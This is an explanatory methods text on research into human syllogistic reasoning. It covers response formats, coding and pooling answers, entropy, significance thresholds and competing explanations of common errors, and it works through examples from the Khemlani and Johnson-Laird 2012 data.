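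The problem AI2, "All B are A, some C are B", supports their doubts. If "some" meant "some but not all", nothing would follow. The Cs that are B would have to be A, but the remaining Cs might be A too, which would make "some but not all C are A" false. Yet 90% of the answers in the 2012 pool were "some" conclusions that are valid in ordinary logic. People may well report the conversational meaning when asked about it but not apply it consistently when they reason.

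When scoring, researchers should therefore not require a participant's selections to match the full list of valid conclusions. On AA1, someone who selects only "All A are C" omits two valid conclusions, but may have made no mistake given how they understand "some".

### Asking what is possible or likely

In the experiments described so far, people had to say what must be true. In *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Brand and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format but asked 50 people to select possible conclusions and 49 to select likely ones. They compared these answers with those of the 100 people who had selected necessary conclusions.

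The correct answers to the "possible" question can be determined exactly. A conclusion is possible unless its direct denial follows from the premises. For example, "Some A are C" is impossible when "No A are C" follows. The 64 problems have 48 valid conclusions, so 48 of the 512 combinations of premises and conclusion are impossible and 464 are possible, an average of 7.25 per problem. Participants selected an average of only 3.08 per problem. About 98% of their selections were correct, but they found only 36% of the conclusions they should have selected.

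The researchers attribute much of this to how people interpret the quantifiers, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. On the 37 problems where nothing follows, all eight conclusions are possible, and reading "some" as "some but not all" would rule out few or none of them. People may also have stopped looking once they had found a few, or assumed that all their selections had to be true together. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, selected an average of 3.50 conclusions, compared with 2.68 for the rest.

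The question also changed which conclusions people selected together:

| Participants who selected | Also selected | Necessary | Likely | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" | "Some" | 23.2% | 27.7% | 60.5% |
| "No" | "Some are not" | 8.8% | 14.1% | 46.1% |
| "Some" | "Some are not" | 58.3% | 60.9% | 79.2% |
| "Some are not" | "Some" | 61.7% | 64.3% | 75.5% |

Most participants in the new experiments also read "some" as excluding "all". Only 26% of the "possible" group and 18% of the "likely" group said that it could mean "all". Two contradictory conclusions can each be possible, so participants who excluded "all" could consistently select both, but they could not do so when the question was what must be true. The first row therefore changes a great deal even though most people in every group understood "some" in the same way.

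The "likely" question has no exact answer key. Any selection of possible conclusions is defensible if it includes all the necessary ones, so the question is useful for studying preferences. The "likely" answers were about equally far from the "necessary" answers (RMSE 0.093) and the "possible" answers (0.101), while the "necessary" and "possible" answers were 0.154 apart. But the most common combination of "likely" selections matched "possible" on 94% of problems and "necessary" on only 78%. The figure of the premises had a slightly larger effect on "likely" answers than on "necessary" ones, and no significant effect on "possible" ones. This supports the view that the figural effect is partly a preference. Each new group had only about 50 people, so these small differences need replication.

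### Adding "most"

Everyday reasoning uses many quantifiers besides the classic four, and the classic results may depend on leaving them out. Brand, Mittenbühler and Ragni (2022), in *Generalizing Syllogistic Reasoning*, added "most" and "most are not". With six possible quantifiers in each premise and four figures, there are 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 problems, and the number of possible answers rises from 9 to 13. Thirty-one Prolific participants answered all 144 problems in single-choice format, over three sessions of about 45 minutes each.

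"Most A are B" means that more As are B than are not, so it supports inferences that "some" does not. If most bakers are artists and most bakers are chemists, the two majorities must overlap, so some artists are chemists. If the premises said "some" instead of "most", no conclusion linking artists and chemists would follow.

On the 64 classic problems, the four extra options made little visible difference. The average RMSE between these answers and those in Ragni2016 was 0.04, about what sampling error alone would produce with groups of 31 and 139. However, the study is too small to rule out a modest effect.

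Mittenbühler, Brand and Ragni repeated the study with 34 more people in *Do Models of Syllogistic Reasoning extend to Generalized Quantifiers?*. The combined group of 65 got 34% of the classic problems right and 25% of the new ones. They answered "nothing follows" about 21% to 22% of the time on both, although it is correct for 58% of the classic problems and 76% of the new ones. Their score on the classic problems is below the 41% for Ragni2016. The longer list of options might be responsible, but so might the longer test or the people recruited.

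"Most" is as ambiguous as "some". Of the first 31 participants, 27 said that "most" excludes "all". Nobody solved the problem "All B are A, most C are not B", whose correct answer is "nothing follows" because there may be no C that is B. If "most C are not B" implies that some C are B, then it follows that some C are A. However, most of the errors remained errors when Brand and colleagues re-marked the answers using the participants' interpretation.

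### Which format to use

For a comparison with the 2012 pool, typed responses restricted to legal forms are the best choice, because people still construct their own conclusions and the researcher doesn't have to discard any answers. "Nothing follows" should stay on the screen throughout, since Billman's results suggest that some people will otherwise forget it. This reminder may make the answer somewhat more common than in the older experiments, which didn't include one.

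Single choice suits large online studies and comparisons with Ragni2016. The order of the nine options should vary between problems so that no answer is chosen more often because it is always at the top.

Multiple choice is the right format for finding out which conclusions people accept or how they understand the quantifiers. Researchers should publish each person's full selection, because neither the discounted shares nor the simple totals show which conclusions people chose together. If researchers need to know that people rejected a conclusion, they would do better to ask for a yes or no on each of the eight, using only some of the problems to keep the test bearable.

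A study of preferences needs both the conclusion each participant favours and the others they accept. The researcher can ask for a single typed answer first, then show the list of possible conclusions and invite additions. If participants saw the list first, it could influence the answer that is meant to be spontaneous.

Brand and Ragni suggest that researchers can combine data from different formats for general modelling, especially for machine-learning methods that need many examples. This is reasonable for predicting the most common answers, but risky for studying the direction of conclusions or how often people answer "nothing follows", because the format can affect those results as much as the reasoning does.

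## Turning raw answers into a response table and checking its reliability

After the last session, the researcher has to turn thousands of answers into a table with 64 rows and nine columns. Most of the work is counting, but a few decisions can change a percentage or put it in the wrong row. The 2012 table by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird is good to practise on because later papers use it so often and readers can check some of the choices behind it using its printed numbers.

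### Coding each answer

Single-choice answers are already coded. Typed or spoken conclusions need coding rules, which the researcher should write down before reading the answers. Most cases are simple. "None of the artists is a chemist" is Eac, and "Not all artists are chemists" is Oac. "Only chemists are artists" takes more thought. It means the same as "All artists are chemists" (Aac), but Khemlani and Johnson-Laird cite an experiment in which people found premises with "only" harder than equivalent premises with "all". It is safest to code by meaning and keep the original wording in a separate column, so that other researchers can recode it.

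A blank should not count as "nothing follows". That answer is often correct, so filling blanks with it would often score skipped problems as correct. Some people give more than one conclusion, though Khemlani observes that reasoners tend to describe just one or two of the possible answers. When someone gives two, the researcher can keep the first or count each as half a response, as long as the same rule applies to everyone.

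The direction of a conclusion depends on the order of the premises, because A is the end term of the first premise and C is the end term of the second. If another laboratory presents the premises of EA1 in the opposite order, as "All bakers are chemists, no artists are bakers," the chemists become A and the artists become C. The problem is then AE2, and the answer "No artists are chemists" changes from Eac to Eca. Anyone combining the two datasets has to recode both the problem and the answers.

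### What to do with answers that fit nowhere

Some answers mention the middle term, use a quantifier such as "most", or make no sense. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird call these miscellaneous errors and keep them in the total, so many of their rows add up to less than 100%. The missing share is about 2% for EA1 and 11% for AE1.

The alternative is the rescaling that Brand and Ragni used. If m is the unclassified share, each remaining share becomes

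normalised p(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − m).

On EA1 this raises the share of "No A are C" from 71% to about 72%, a much smaller change than on AE1. Either treatment is defensible, but a paper should report m for every problem because readers need it to convert one kind of table into the other.

### Choosing studies to pool

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird searched PsycINFO, Google Scholar and Medline for work up to 2011, using terms for syllogisms, quantifiers and the effect of figure. They also checked reference lists and asked experts about dissertations, book chapters and unpublished articles. They included only experiments that covered all 64 problems and let participants draw their own conclusions. They excluded any study that allowed only conclusions running from C to A.

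The last rule excluded a lot of data from the 2012 pool. Chater and Oaksford had already pooled five experiments in 1999, and two of these, by Dickstein, had 98 participants between them. Dickstein's participants chose from conclusions that all put C before A. To combine their answers with the others, Chater and Oaksford ignored the order of the terms and reduced the nine answers to five: "all", "some", "no", "some are not" and "nothing follows". Their pool therefore cannot show whether people prefer "No A are C" to "No C are A", as the 2012 pool can. Only three of the six experiments in the 2012 pool are also in the earlier one.

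When the studies differ in size, the researcher has to decide how much weight each gets. Adding up the counts gives every set of answers the same weight:

pooled share = (total number of people giving the answer) / (total number of people).

Averaging the studies' percentages gives every study the same weight instead. Suppose half of the 56 Florida participants give some answer, but only 20% of each of the five groups of 20 do. Adding the counts gives 48 out of 156, or 31%, while averaging the six percentages gives 25%. Adding counts is usually better because larger samples have less random error. The sum should include unclassified answers, and any normalising should wait until the end. Otherwise the weight of a study depends partly on how many of its answers were usable.

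The Columbia students are in the pool twice and supply 26% of its answers. A researcher who wants each person to count once can average these students' two sittings before pooling. This requires the separate tables, so anyone who publishes a pool should publish those tables too.

### When the same code means different problems

Because sources number the figures differently, a merge based on problem codes can go wrong without any visible sign. In the 1999 table, for example, "EA1" stands for the problem coded EA2 here, and the problem coded EA1 here appears as "EA4":

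| Table and label | Premises | "No" conclusions, both directions | "Nothing follows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, EA1 | No A are B, all B are C | 82% | 10% |
| 1999, EA1 | No B are A, all C are B | 87% | 4% |
| 1999, EA4 | No A are B, all B are C | 61% | 24% |

The two rows labelled EA1 describe different problems, and a "no" conclusion is valid only for the second. A researcher who merged them would see 82% and 87% and conclude that the studies agree well. The correct match shows less agreement, probably because Dickstein's participants could not answer "No A are C".

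Khemlani notes that some numbering systems also take the conclusion into account. With the traditional numbering, all 64 rows end up misplaced. *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* uses the same four figures as the 2012 paper but lists the last two in the opposite order. A reader who numbers them as they appear will swap figures 3 and 4, an error that misplaces only 32 rows and is harder to notice.

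Matching problems by their premises prevents both errors. Known patterns, such as the figural effect in figures 1 and 2, provide a quick check on a finished table. Comparing AI3 with AI4 helps tell figure 3 from figure 4, because in the 2012 pool 37% answered "nothing follows" to AI3 and 6% to AI4.

### Reading a row and calculating its entropy

Copying numbers out of a PDF can cause a similar problem. The 2012 table leaves a cell empty when an answer has no share to report, and text extraction drops the empty cells. The extracted EA1 row has only seven numbers (1, 71, 1, 1, 11, 3 and 10) for nine columns. Filling the columns from the left would put the 11% under "All C are A" and the 10% under "Some C are A", and would show nobody answering "nothing follows".

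The table's accuracy column helps catch this. It gives 3% for EA1, so the 3 must belong to Oca, the only valid conclusion. For the 37 problems without a valid conclusion, the accuracy must equal the last number in the row. These checks do not determine where every number belongs. Two of the 1% shares on EA1 could belong to any two of Iac, Oac and Aca, so the researcher still has to look at the original page.

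Entropy summarises how widely the answers to a problem are spread. If pᵢ is the share of answer i, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer. It reaches its maximum, log₂ 9 or 3.17 bits, if all nine answers are equally common. For "No A are C" on EA1, the share is 0.71 and log₂ 0.71 is −0.494, so this answer contributes 0.71 × 0.494 = 0.351 bits. The whole row works out as follows:

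| Answer to EA1 | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No A are C (Eac) | 71% | 0.351 |
| No C are A (Eca) | 11% | 0.350 |
| Nothing follows | 10% | 0.332 |
| Some C are not A (Oca) | 3% | 0.152 |
| Three other answers | 1% each | 0.199 in total |
| Sum | 98% | 1.384 |

The published value is 1.52 bits, 0.14 more than the calculated 1.38. Normalising the shares doesn't change the result, but counting the unclassified 2% as a tenth kind of answer adds 0.02 × 5.644 = 0.113 bits and brings the total to 1.50.

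Rounding can account for the rest. In a pool of 156, a printed 1% can mean one answer or two. Suppose the counts were 110, 17, 16, 5, 2, 2 and 2, with two answers unclassified. These round to the printed percentages, and their entropy is 1.52 bits. Other counts also fit, so these may not be the actual ones. But if all 156 sets of answers have equal weight, any counts that match the printed row give at most 1.44 bits when the unclassified answers are left out.

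AE1 is a good test of this explanation because 11% of its answers are unclassified. Its printed shares give an entropy of 0.77 bits, or 0.70 after normalising. Counting the unclassified answers as a tenth category gives 1.12 bits, close to the published 1.08, which supports the explanation.

This affects comparisons with language models, because a model that has to pick one of nine answers has no tenth category, so its entropy is not comparable with the published human entropies. On AE1, a model with exactly the normalised human distribution would appear 0.38 bits less varied than people. Recalculating the human entropies from the nine normalised shares removes this mismatch. Small samples also tend to give entropies that are too low, because they miss rare answers.

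### Where the 16% threshold comes from

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird used their 16% threshold to separate the answers that a theory should predict from occasional slips. The threshold comes from a binomial test. If n people each pick one of the nine answers at random, the probability that at least k of them pick a particular one is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ (n choose j) (1/9)ʲ (8/9)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

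The answer is significant at the usual 5% level if this probability is below 0.05. With 156 people, guessing would give each answer about 17 times. The probability of 24 or more is 0.063 and that of 25 or more is 0.039, so an answer needs 25 people, or 16.0%. The calculation for other sample sizes gives different thresholds:

| People | Needed for significance | As a share | Number who meet the 16% rule | Chance that guessing meets the 16% rule |
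|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 4 | 17.5% |
| 56 | 11 | 19.6% | 9 | 16.5% |
| 100 | 17 | 17% | 16 | 8.6% |
| 139 | 23 | 16.5% | 23 | 3.4% |
| 156 | 25 | 16.0% | 25 | 3.9% |

The 16% rule therefore suits the whole pool and the 139 people in Ragni2016. It is slightly too lenient for the 100 people in the multiple-choice study, to which Brand and Ragni also applied it, and much too lenient for a group of 20, where only four people have to give the same answer for it to count as reliable. Yet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird write that they applied the rule in each of their six studies, five of which had 20 participants. If everyone in a group of 20 guessed, about 100 of the 576 cells in its table would still count as reliable. With the correct threshold of six people, about 11 would.

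Even with the correct threshold, some cells pass by chance because the test covers 576 of them. If 156 participants all guessed evenly among the nine options, around 22 cells would pass. Real participants don't guess that evenly. Someone who has lost interest may repeat a quantifier from the premises or answer "nothing follows" every time, which could push an answer over the threshold without any reasoning.

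### What the threshold throws away

Sorting answers into reliable and unreliable discards how often people gave each one. On II1 ("Some A are B, some B are C"), 61% of responses in the pool are "Some A are C" and 33% are "nothing follows". On II4 ("Some B are A, some B are C"), the figures are 26% and 61%. After sorting, the two problems have identical rows, even though most people get the first wrong and the second right.

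The EA1 row keeps only one answer, "No A are C". The test removes the reverse conclusion, "No C are A" (11%), "nothing follows" (10%) and the correct answer (3%). Khemlani and Johnson-Laird hold that a theory should not predict unreliable answers, so a theory that correctly predicts that a few people will solve EA1 loses credit for it. But an answer can fail the test without being a slip, because failing means only that it is not clearly more common than guessing would make it. With 156 people, an answer with a true share of 10% will usually fail.

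Khemlani later redrew the table as a chart in shades of grey, with shares of 16% or less in white. The chart makes the main patterns easy to see, but it isn't a reliable source of numbers. According to its caption, nearly 100% of participants answered "All A are C" to AA1, while the figure in the table is 81%. It is better to score a theory or model against the full shares and their sampling error, and to report the reliable answers only as a supplement.

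### How well the six experiments agree

Pooling makes sense only if the studies are measuring much the same thing. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested this with Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. Each study ranks the problems, for example from easiest to hardest. The ranks of each problem are then added up across the studies. If the studies agree, some problems have low totals and others high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. For m studies and n problems without ties,

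W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the problems' totals and the average total.

Suppose two studies rank three problems 1, 2, 3 and a third study ranks them 1, 3, 2. The problems' rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6, so the sum of squared deviations is S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Kendall's W is then 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

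Kendall's W is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of studies, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of studies. For six unrelated rankings, W averages about 0.17 rather than 0, so a middling value indicates less agreement than it seems to.

| What the six experiments rank | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the 27 valid problems | 0.86 | 0.83 |
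| Difficulty of the 37 problems where nothing follows | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of all 64 problems | 0.45 | 0.34 |

All three values of W are far above chance (p < 0.001). The studies clearly agree on which valid problems are easy and which are hard. They agree less on the other 37 problems, perhaps because those are closer in difficulty. In the pool, 26 of the 37 have between 28% and 57% correct answers. In a sample of 20 participants, each of those percentages has a standard error of about 11 points, so sampling error alone would reorder many of these problems.

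Entropy is the least stable of the three. One experiment of this size does not reliably predict which problems will produce the widest spread of answers in the next. Small samples probably explain much of this instability, since a few rare answers can change a row's entropy considerably. The pooled entropies should be more dependable than those of any single study, but W does not measure how much more.

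Two of the six experiments tested the same Columbia students, so the studies look more alike than they would with six separate groups. The effect is small because this overlap affects only one of the 15 pairs of experiments. Even if the two rankings in that pair had been identical, the average correlation among the other 14 pairs would be about 0.82 for the valid problems, 0.54 for the invalid ones and 0.29 for entropy.

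### What the agreement leaves untested

Rankings don't reflect the overall level of performance. According to Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, the Columbia students drew valid conclusions on 55% of problems and the Milan students on 37%. Two groups could differ by that much even if the problems had the same order of difficulty in both. The pooled table is therefore better evidence of the relative difficulty of problems than of the exact percentage of people who will solve each one, such as 31% for AA3.

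The three statistics also don't test whether people in different studies make the same mistakes. Two groups could find EA1 equally hard and spread their answers equally widely while preferring different wrong conclusions. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird checked whether each theory predicted all six experiments about equally well, and found only one marginal exception. But this check is indirect, since a theory can have the same success rate in two studies for different reasons.

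Five of the six experiments, with 100 of the 156 sets of answers, come from Johnson-Laird and his collaborators. The sixth is the Florida study by Roberts, Newstead and Griggs (2001), *Quantifier interpretation and syllogistic reasoning*, which tested whether how people understand words such as "some" explains their answers. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that many of the studies came from one laboratory. They checked for publication bias by testing whether the theories' success depended on sample size. No theory's overall score depended on it, but the share of reliable answers predicted by Johnson-Laird's own theory did.

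That test can't be conclusive because it compares five experiments from one group, which had 20 participants each, with a single experiment from another group in Florida, which had 56. Any difference in results could be due to the sample size, the laboratory or the participants. Similar results would be only weak evidence that the laboratory didn't influence the materials, instructions or coding, because they would rest on one outside study.

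The best evidence that the table generalizes is that Brand and Ragni found it closely matches Ragni2016, despite the different participants and response format. Shares in the two tables typically differed by about 6 percentage points, so a model that differs from the 2012 table by that much is as close to it as another group of people was.

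## What the answer distributions show that accuracy does not

Each row of the response table shows which conclusions people preferred, how much they agreed, and how often they thought nothing followed. Unless otherwise noted, the percentages below come from Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's 2012 pool, and the averages and regressions use its printed, rounded figures.

### Which problems are hard

Accuracy ranges from 90% on AI2 ("All B are A, some C are B") to 1% on AE2 ("All B are A, no C are B") among valid problems, and from 76% on EE3 ("No A are B, no C are B") to 12% on IA2 ("Some B are A, all C are B") among invalid ones.

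The valid problems fall mostly into two groups. Nine have accuracies of 78% or more, 16 are at 44% or below, and the other two are at 54%. On all nine easy problems, the usual correct answer repeats a quantifier from the premises. People can therefore get these problems right by copying the quantifier without reasoning, so a theory gains little support from ranking them as easy.

Five of the eight hardest valid problems (AA4, AE2, AE4, EA1 and EA4) are the ones whose conclusions depend on there being some Bs. A participant who reads "all" in the modern way should answer "nothing follows" to these, but only 10% to 22% of participants gave that answer. Counting it as correct would raise accuracy on EA1 from 3% to 13% and on AA4 from 16% to 38%. All five problems would still be hard, so the choice of logic explains little of their difficulty.

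Chance accuracy also varies between problems. Someone picking at random from the nine answers would be right 44% of the time on AE1, which has four valid conclusions, but only 11% of the time on EA1, which has one.

### Which way the conclusion runs

IA1 ("Some A are B, all B are C") is the same problem as AI2 with the premises swapped and the end terms renamed. "Some A are C" and "Some C are A" are valid for both, so accuracy does not distinguish between them. In the 1978 Columbia experiment, 15 students answered IA1 with "Some A are C" and two with "Some C are A". On AI2, 16 answered "Some C are A" and one "Some A are C". The pooled data have the same pattern, with 82% against 6% on IA1 and 71% against 20% on AI2.

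Brand and Ragni measure the figural effect as the share of answers in the expected direction minus the share in the other direction, which gives 76 points on IA1 and 51 on AI2. Averaging over the 32 problems in figures 1 and 2 gives a value for the whole table, which is much smaller when people can select several conclusions. Eisape and colleagues instead add up the answers within each figure and take the absolute difference between the two directions. This is never negative, so the researcher has to check separately that the effect is in the expected direction.

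The difference between the two directions also depends on whether the total includes "nothing follows" answers. If 60% of answers run from A to C, 20% run from C to A and 20% are "nothing follows", the difference is 40 points. Without the "nothing follows" answers, it is 50 points.

The figure can also stop people from finding a valid conclusion. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report that in the 1978 data people drew about 80% of valid conclusions that ran in the expected direction and about 20% of those that ran against it. These percentages come from different problems, which may differ in other ways. The pooled table allows a tighter comparison. The four EI problems are logically identical and differ only in word order, because "no" and "some" statements mean the same in either direction. The same is true within the sets of four IE, four II and four EE problems.

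| Problems | Correct answer | Figure 1 | Figure 2 | Figure 3 | Figure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | Some C are not A | 8% | 37% | 21% | 15% |
| IE | Some A are not C | 44% | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| II | Nothing follows | 33% | 30% | 51% | 61% |
| EE | Nothing follows | 44% | 44% | 76% | 66% |

The correct answer to the EI problems runs from C to A. In figure 1, where people usually answer from A to C, 8% found it. In figure 2, where they usually answer from C to A, 37% did. The correct answer to the IE problems runs from A to C, and those problems are easier in figure 1. So the figural effect influences how often people find the correct answer, not just which of two equivalent wordings they choose.

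Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe a small general preference for A-to-C conclusions in figures 3 and 4, but in figure 3 this average hides strong preferences in opposite directions. On IA3 ("Some A are B, all C are B"), 50% answered "Some A are C" and 12% answered "Some C are A". On AI3 ("All A are B, some C are B"), 13% answered "Some A are C" and 43% answered "Some C are A". In both cases, the subject of the "some" premise tended to become the subject of the conclusion.

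Chater and Oaksford's rule predicts this. If the less informative premise begins with an end term, that term becomes the subject of the conclusion. Otherwise, the end term of the other premise does. They rank "all" as most informative, then "some", "no" and "some are not". The rule does less well on IA4, where it predicts "Some C are A". That answer made up 37% of responses, while "Some A are C" made up 44%.

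### When most people agree on a wrong answer

Across the 64 problems, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found a correlation of −0.52 between accuracy and entropy, so answers usually vary more on problems that fewer people get right. This is partly arithmetic. If 76% of people give the only correct answer, as on EE3, the remaining 24% can add only limited variety. When accuracy is low, entropy can be high or low, because the wrong answers may be scattered or all the same.

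The correlation is also stronger for the 27 valid problems (−0.65) than for the 37 invalid ones (about −0.3), as calculated from the printed figures.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird conclude that a syllogism is difficult when people are unsure what to answer, rather than sure of the wrong answer. The clearest exception is EA1, for which 71% gave the invalid answer "No A are C" and only 3% answered correctly, even though its entropy of 1.52 bits is lower than that of most problems.

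Eisape and colleagues find such cases by fitting a straight line that predicts accuracy from entropy over the 27 valid problems. A problem's residual is its actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, so a large negative residual means that people did much worse than their level of agreement would suggest. They applied this to Ragni2016. For the 2012 pool, the line is

predicted accuracy = 133.6 − 45.0 × entropy in bits.

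For EA1 the line predicts 65%, a residual of −62 points. AE2 has a residual of −50, followed by AE4 (−31), EI1 (−29) and AA4 (−27). Eisape and colleagues measure entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), which changes the slope of the line but not the residuals. They call the three largest outliers fallacies, but the pooled data show a clear gap after the second and none after the third. EA1 and AE2 are the same problem with the premises swapped, so they amount to one strong fallacy.

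Limiting the line to valid problems misses another case, AI1 ("All A are B, some B are C"), where 70% answered "Some A are C" although nothing follows. Agreement on EA1 was almost exactly the same. When the line covers all 64 problems, AI1 has the third-largest negative residual, at −41. The share of people giving the most common wrong answer is worth listing beside the residuals, since it can be calculated for every problem without a line.

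Entropy also counts a difference in word order as a disagreement. On AE3, 33% answered "No A are C" and 47% answered "No C are A". These answers are equivalent and both correct, but the split between them helps raise the entropy to 1.77 bits. Word order also accounts for most of the gap between EA1 (1.52 bits) and AE2 (1.84 bits), because the "no" answers to AE2 divide more evenly between the two directions. Researchers who want to know whether people agree on the content of a conclusion should merge equivalent answers before calculating entropy.

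### When people answer "nothing follows"

In the pool, "no valid conclusion" made up an average of 41% of answers to invalid problems, where it is right, and 14% of answers to valid problems, where it is wrong. *When Does a Reasoner Respond* (Ragni, Dames and colleagues, 2019) reports 36.5% and 16.9% for Ragni2016. People can evidently tell the two kinds of problem apart to some extent, but they give this answer too seldom. It made up 29% of all answers in Ragni2016, although it is correct for 58% of problems.

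The real shortfall may be larger because of how the researchers excluded participants. They tested 204 people and excluded 64 whose accuracy was no better than guessing, with a cutoff of 12 correct answers on the 64 problems. Someone who never answers "nothing follows" can be right only on the 27 valid problems, while someone who always gives that answer gets 37 right. The cutoff is therefore much more likely to remove people who avoid "nothing follows" than people who overuse it. Even so, eight of the 139 who remained never gave that answer.

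*Modeling Human Syllogistic Reasoning* (Riesterer, Brand and colleagues, 2019) reports that "nothing follows" was the most common answer to only 25 of the 37 invalid problems in the same data. In the 2012 pool, it was the most common answer to 22. The 15 exceptions include all nine invalid problems with an "all" premise, on which "nothing follows" made up an average of 21% of answers, compared with 48% on the other 28 invalid problems. The remaining six exceptions (II1, II2, IO1, OI2, EE1 and OO1) are all in figures 1 and 2.

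Figure has an effect even when people have little time. In a 1984 experiment that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe, participants had 10 seconds for each problem:

| "Nothing follows" on invalid problems | Figure 1 | Figure 2 | Figure 3 | Figure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per problem | 50% | 57% | 70% | 86% |
| 2012 pool | 30% | 34% | 49% | 57% |

None of the invalid problems in figure 4 has an "all" premise, which exaggerates that figure's lead in both rows. But figure also matters among the II problems, which are logically identical. The hurried participants gave the answer far more often too, perhaps because it is easy to give when there is no time to solve the problem.

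Several theories treat "nothing follows" as a last resort that people give after failing to find a conclusion. If so, it should take longer than other answers. Ragni and colleagues found this only on valid problems, where "nothing follows" took 20.2 seconds on average and other conclusions took 16.6. On invalid problems, the times were 16.4 and 16.6 seconds. People also gave "nothing follows" more often on problems with higher entropy, but only among valid problems (a rank correlation of 0.69). The times on invalid problems may mix slow, failed searches with quick recognition that nothing can follow.

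Participants also answered "no valid conclusion" more often as the session went on. The increase was about the same on valid and invalid problems, so it is hard to explain as an improvement in logic. Ragni and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant at first because the answer feels like giving up, and then lose that reluctance, or that they get tired. The procedure may also have contributed. Everyone began with AA1, AI2, EA3 and IA4 in some order, and all four have valid conclusions, so participants had reason at first to expect that every problem would have one.

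In the German study, by contrast, practice improved accuracy only on valid problems, and Dames and colleagues take this as a sign of a bias against "nothing follows". If participants had become more willing to give that answer, accuracy should have risen on the invalid problems instead. The German participants typed their answers, while the Ragni2016 participants pressed the space bar for "nothing follows", which may have made that answer more convenient when they were tired.

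### Three explanations of the same mistake

Most people answer "No A are C" to EA1, but at least three competing explanations predict that answer, so responses to EA1 alone cannot show which is correct.

People may copy the mood of the premises. Under the *matching* hypothesis, they choose the mood of the more cautious premise. "No" is the most cautious mood, "some" and "some are not" rank equally below it, and "all" is the least cautious. Under the older *atmosphere* hypothesis, they combine the moods of the two premises. A negative premise makes the conclusion negative, and a "some" premise makes it a "some" conclusion. If neither premise is negative or a "some" premise, the conclusion is "all".

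Alternatively, people may reverse a premise. Anyone who takes "All B are C" to mean that all C are also B can validly conclude from EA1 that no A are C. But Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's list of predictions gives "nothing follows" for this theory on EA1, so a researcher who wants to test the simple reversal idea should work out its predictions independently.

The remaining explanation is that people stop at the first mental model, meaning the first situation they imagine that fits the premises. For EA1, they might imagine some As that are not B and, separately, some Bs that are C. No A is a C in that situation, and they answer without checking whether one could be.

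Other rows do separate these explanations:

| Problem | Matching | Atmosphere | Reversing "all", then reasoning correctly | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA1 | No | No | No | 71% "No A are C" |
| EI1 | No | Some are not | Some C are not A | 53% "No A are C", 8% "Some C are not A" |
| IE1 | No | Some are not | Some A are not C | 44% "Some A are not C", 24% "No A are C" |
| II1 | Some, or some are not | Some | Nothing follows | 61% "Some A are C", 33% "nothing follows" |
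| II4 | Some, or some are not | Some | Nothing follows | 26% "Some A are C", 61% "nothing follows" |

Matching does well on EI1, and atmosphere does well on IE1. The two problems have the same moods in a different order, so no rule based only on which moods are present can explain both rows. The correct conclusion to IE1 also runs in the direction that figure 1 favours, so some of its 44% may come from correct reasoning.

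Reversing premises does not explain the most common error on II1. "Some A are B" means the same when reversed, so someone who reversed the premises and then reasoned logically would still conclude that nothing follows. Yet 61% answered "Some A are C". On AI1, where reversing "All A are B" would make that conclusion valid, 70% gave it. If the two problems are otherwise alike, reversal adds only about nine points. Loren and Jean Chapman, the psychologists who proposed the reversal theory, also suggested that in such cases people assume things that share a property are probably of the same kind. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird add that if everyone reversed premises freely, there would be no figural effect.

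Neither version of copying can produce "nothing follows", because there is always a mood to copy. Khemlani makes this point about the third of people who answered II1 correctly. The difference between II1 and II4 is even harder to explain by copying, since the moods are the same and only the figure changes.

The first-model explanation can account for both answers to II1. Someone who imagines a person who is A, B and C will answer "Some A are C", and someone who then imagines that the As and Cs are different Bs will answer "nothing follows". But the theory fits the data partly because it predicts so many answers. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird list five of the nine answers as its predictions for EA1, and the same three answers for every II problem, so the theory is compatible with the shift between II1 and II4 but doesn't predict it.

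A better test would compare individuals. People who accept that "All B are A" follows from "All A are B" should make the usual mistakes on EA1 and AI1 more often than other people, but should do no worse on II1. In a similar study, Keith Stenning and Richard Cox gave people inferences from single premises and could partly predict from the results how the same people would answer syllogisms.

### How much people differ

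Individual accuracy among the 20 Columbia and 20 Milan students was spread fairly evenly from 15% to 85%, which the response table cannot show.

Most of the variation between people is in how often they answer "nothing follows". In Ragni2016, the standard deviation of individual accuracy was 27.1 points on invalid problems and 15.3 on valid ones. People with middling scores may therefore answer in quite different ways. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe a study in which three participants hardly ever answered "nothing follows" and drew invalid conclusions instead. Others answered "nothing follows" to almost every problem that requires more than one mental model, so averaging the two groups produces a distribution that describes neither.

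In *How people differ in syllogistic reasoning* (2016), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird looked for such groups among the 20 Columbia students. They calculated how often each student used each of the nine answers, then used a clustering program to sort the students into three groups. They then fitted a computer model of reasoning to each group. One setting is the probability that the model looks for a counterexample to its first conclusion. The best-fitting values were 0.4 for a group they call intuitive, 0.8 for an intermediate group and 1.0 for a deliberative one.

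Twenty people are too few to establish types as distinct as the names suggest. The paper's closing discussion says that the intermediate group does not search for counterexamples, which does not fit a value of 0.8. These students also answered that nothing follows more often than the whole pool did (45% of answers, against 30%), so the proportions of the three groups may be different elsewhere.

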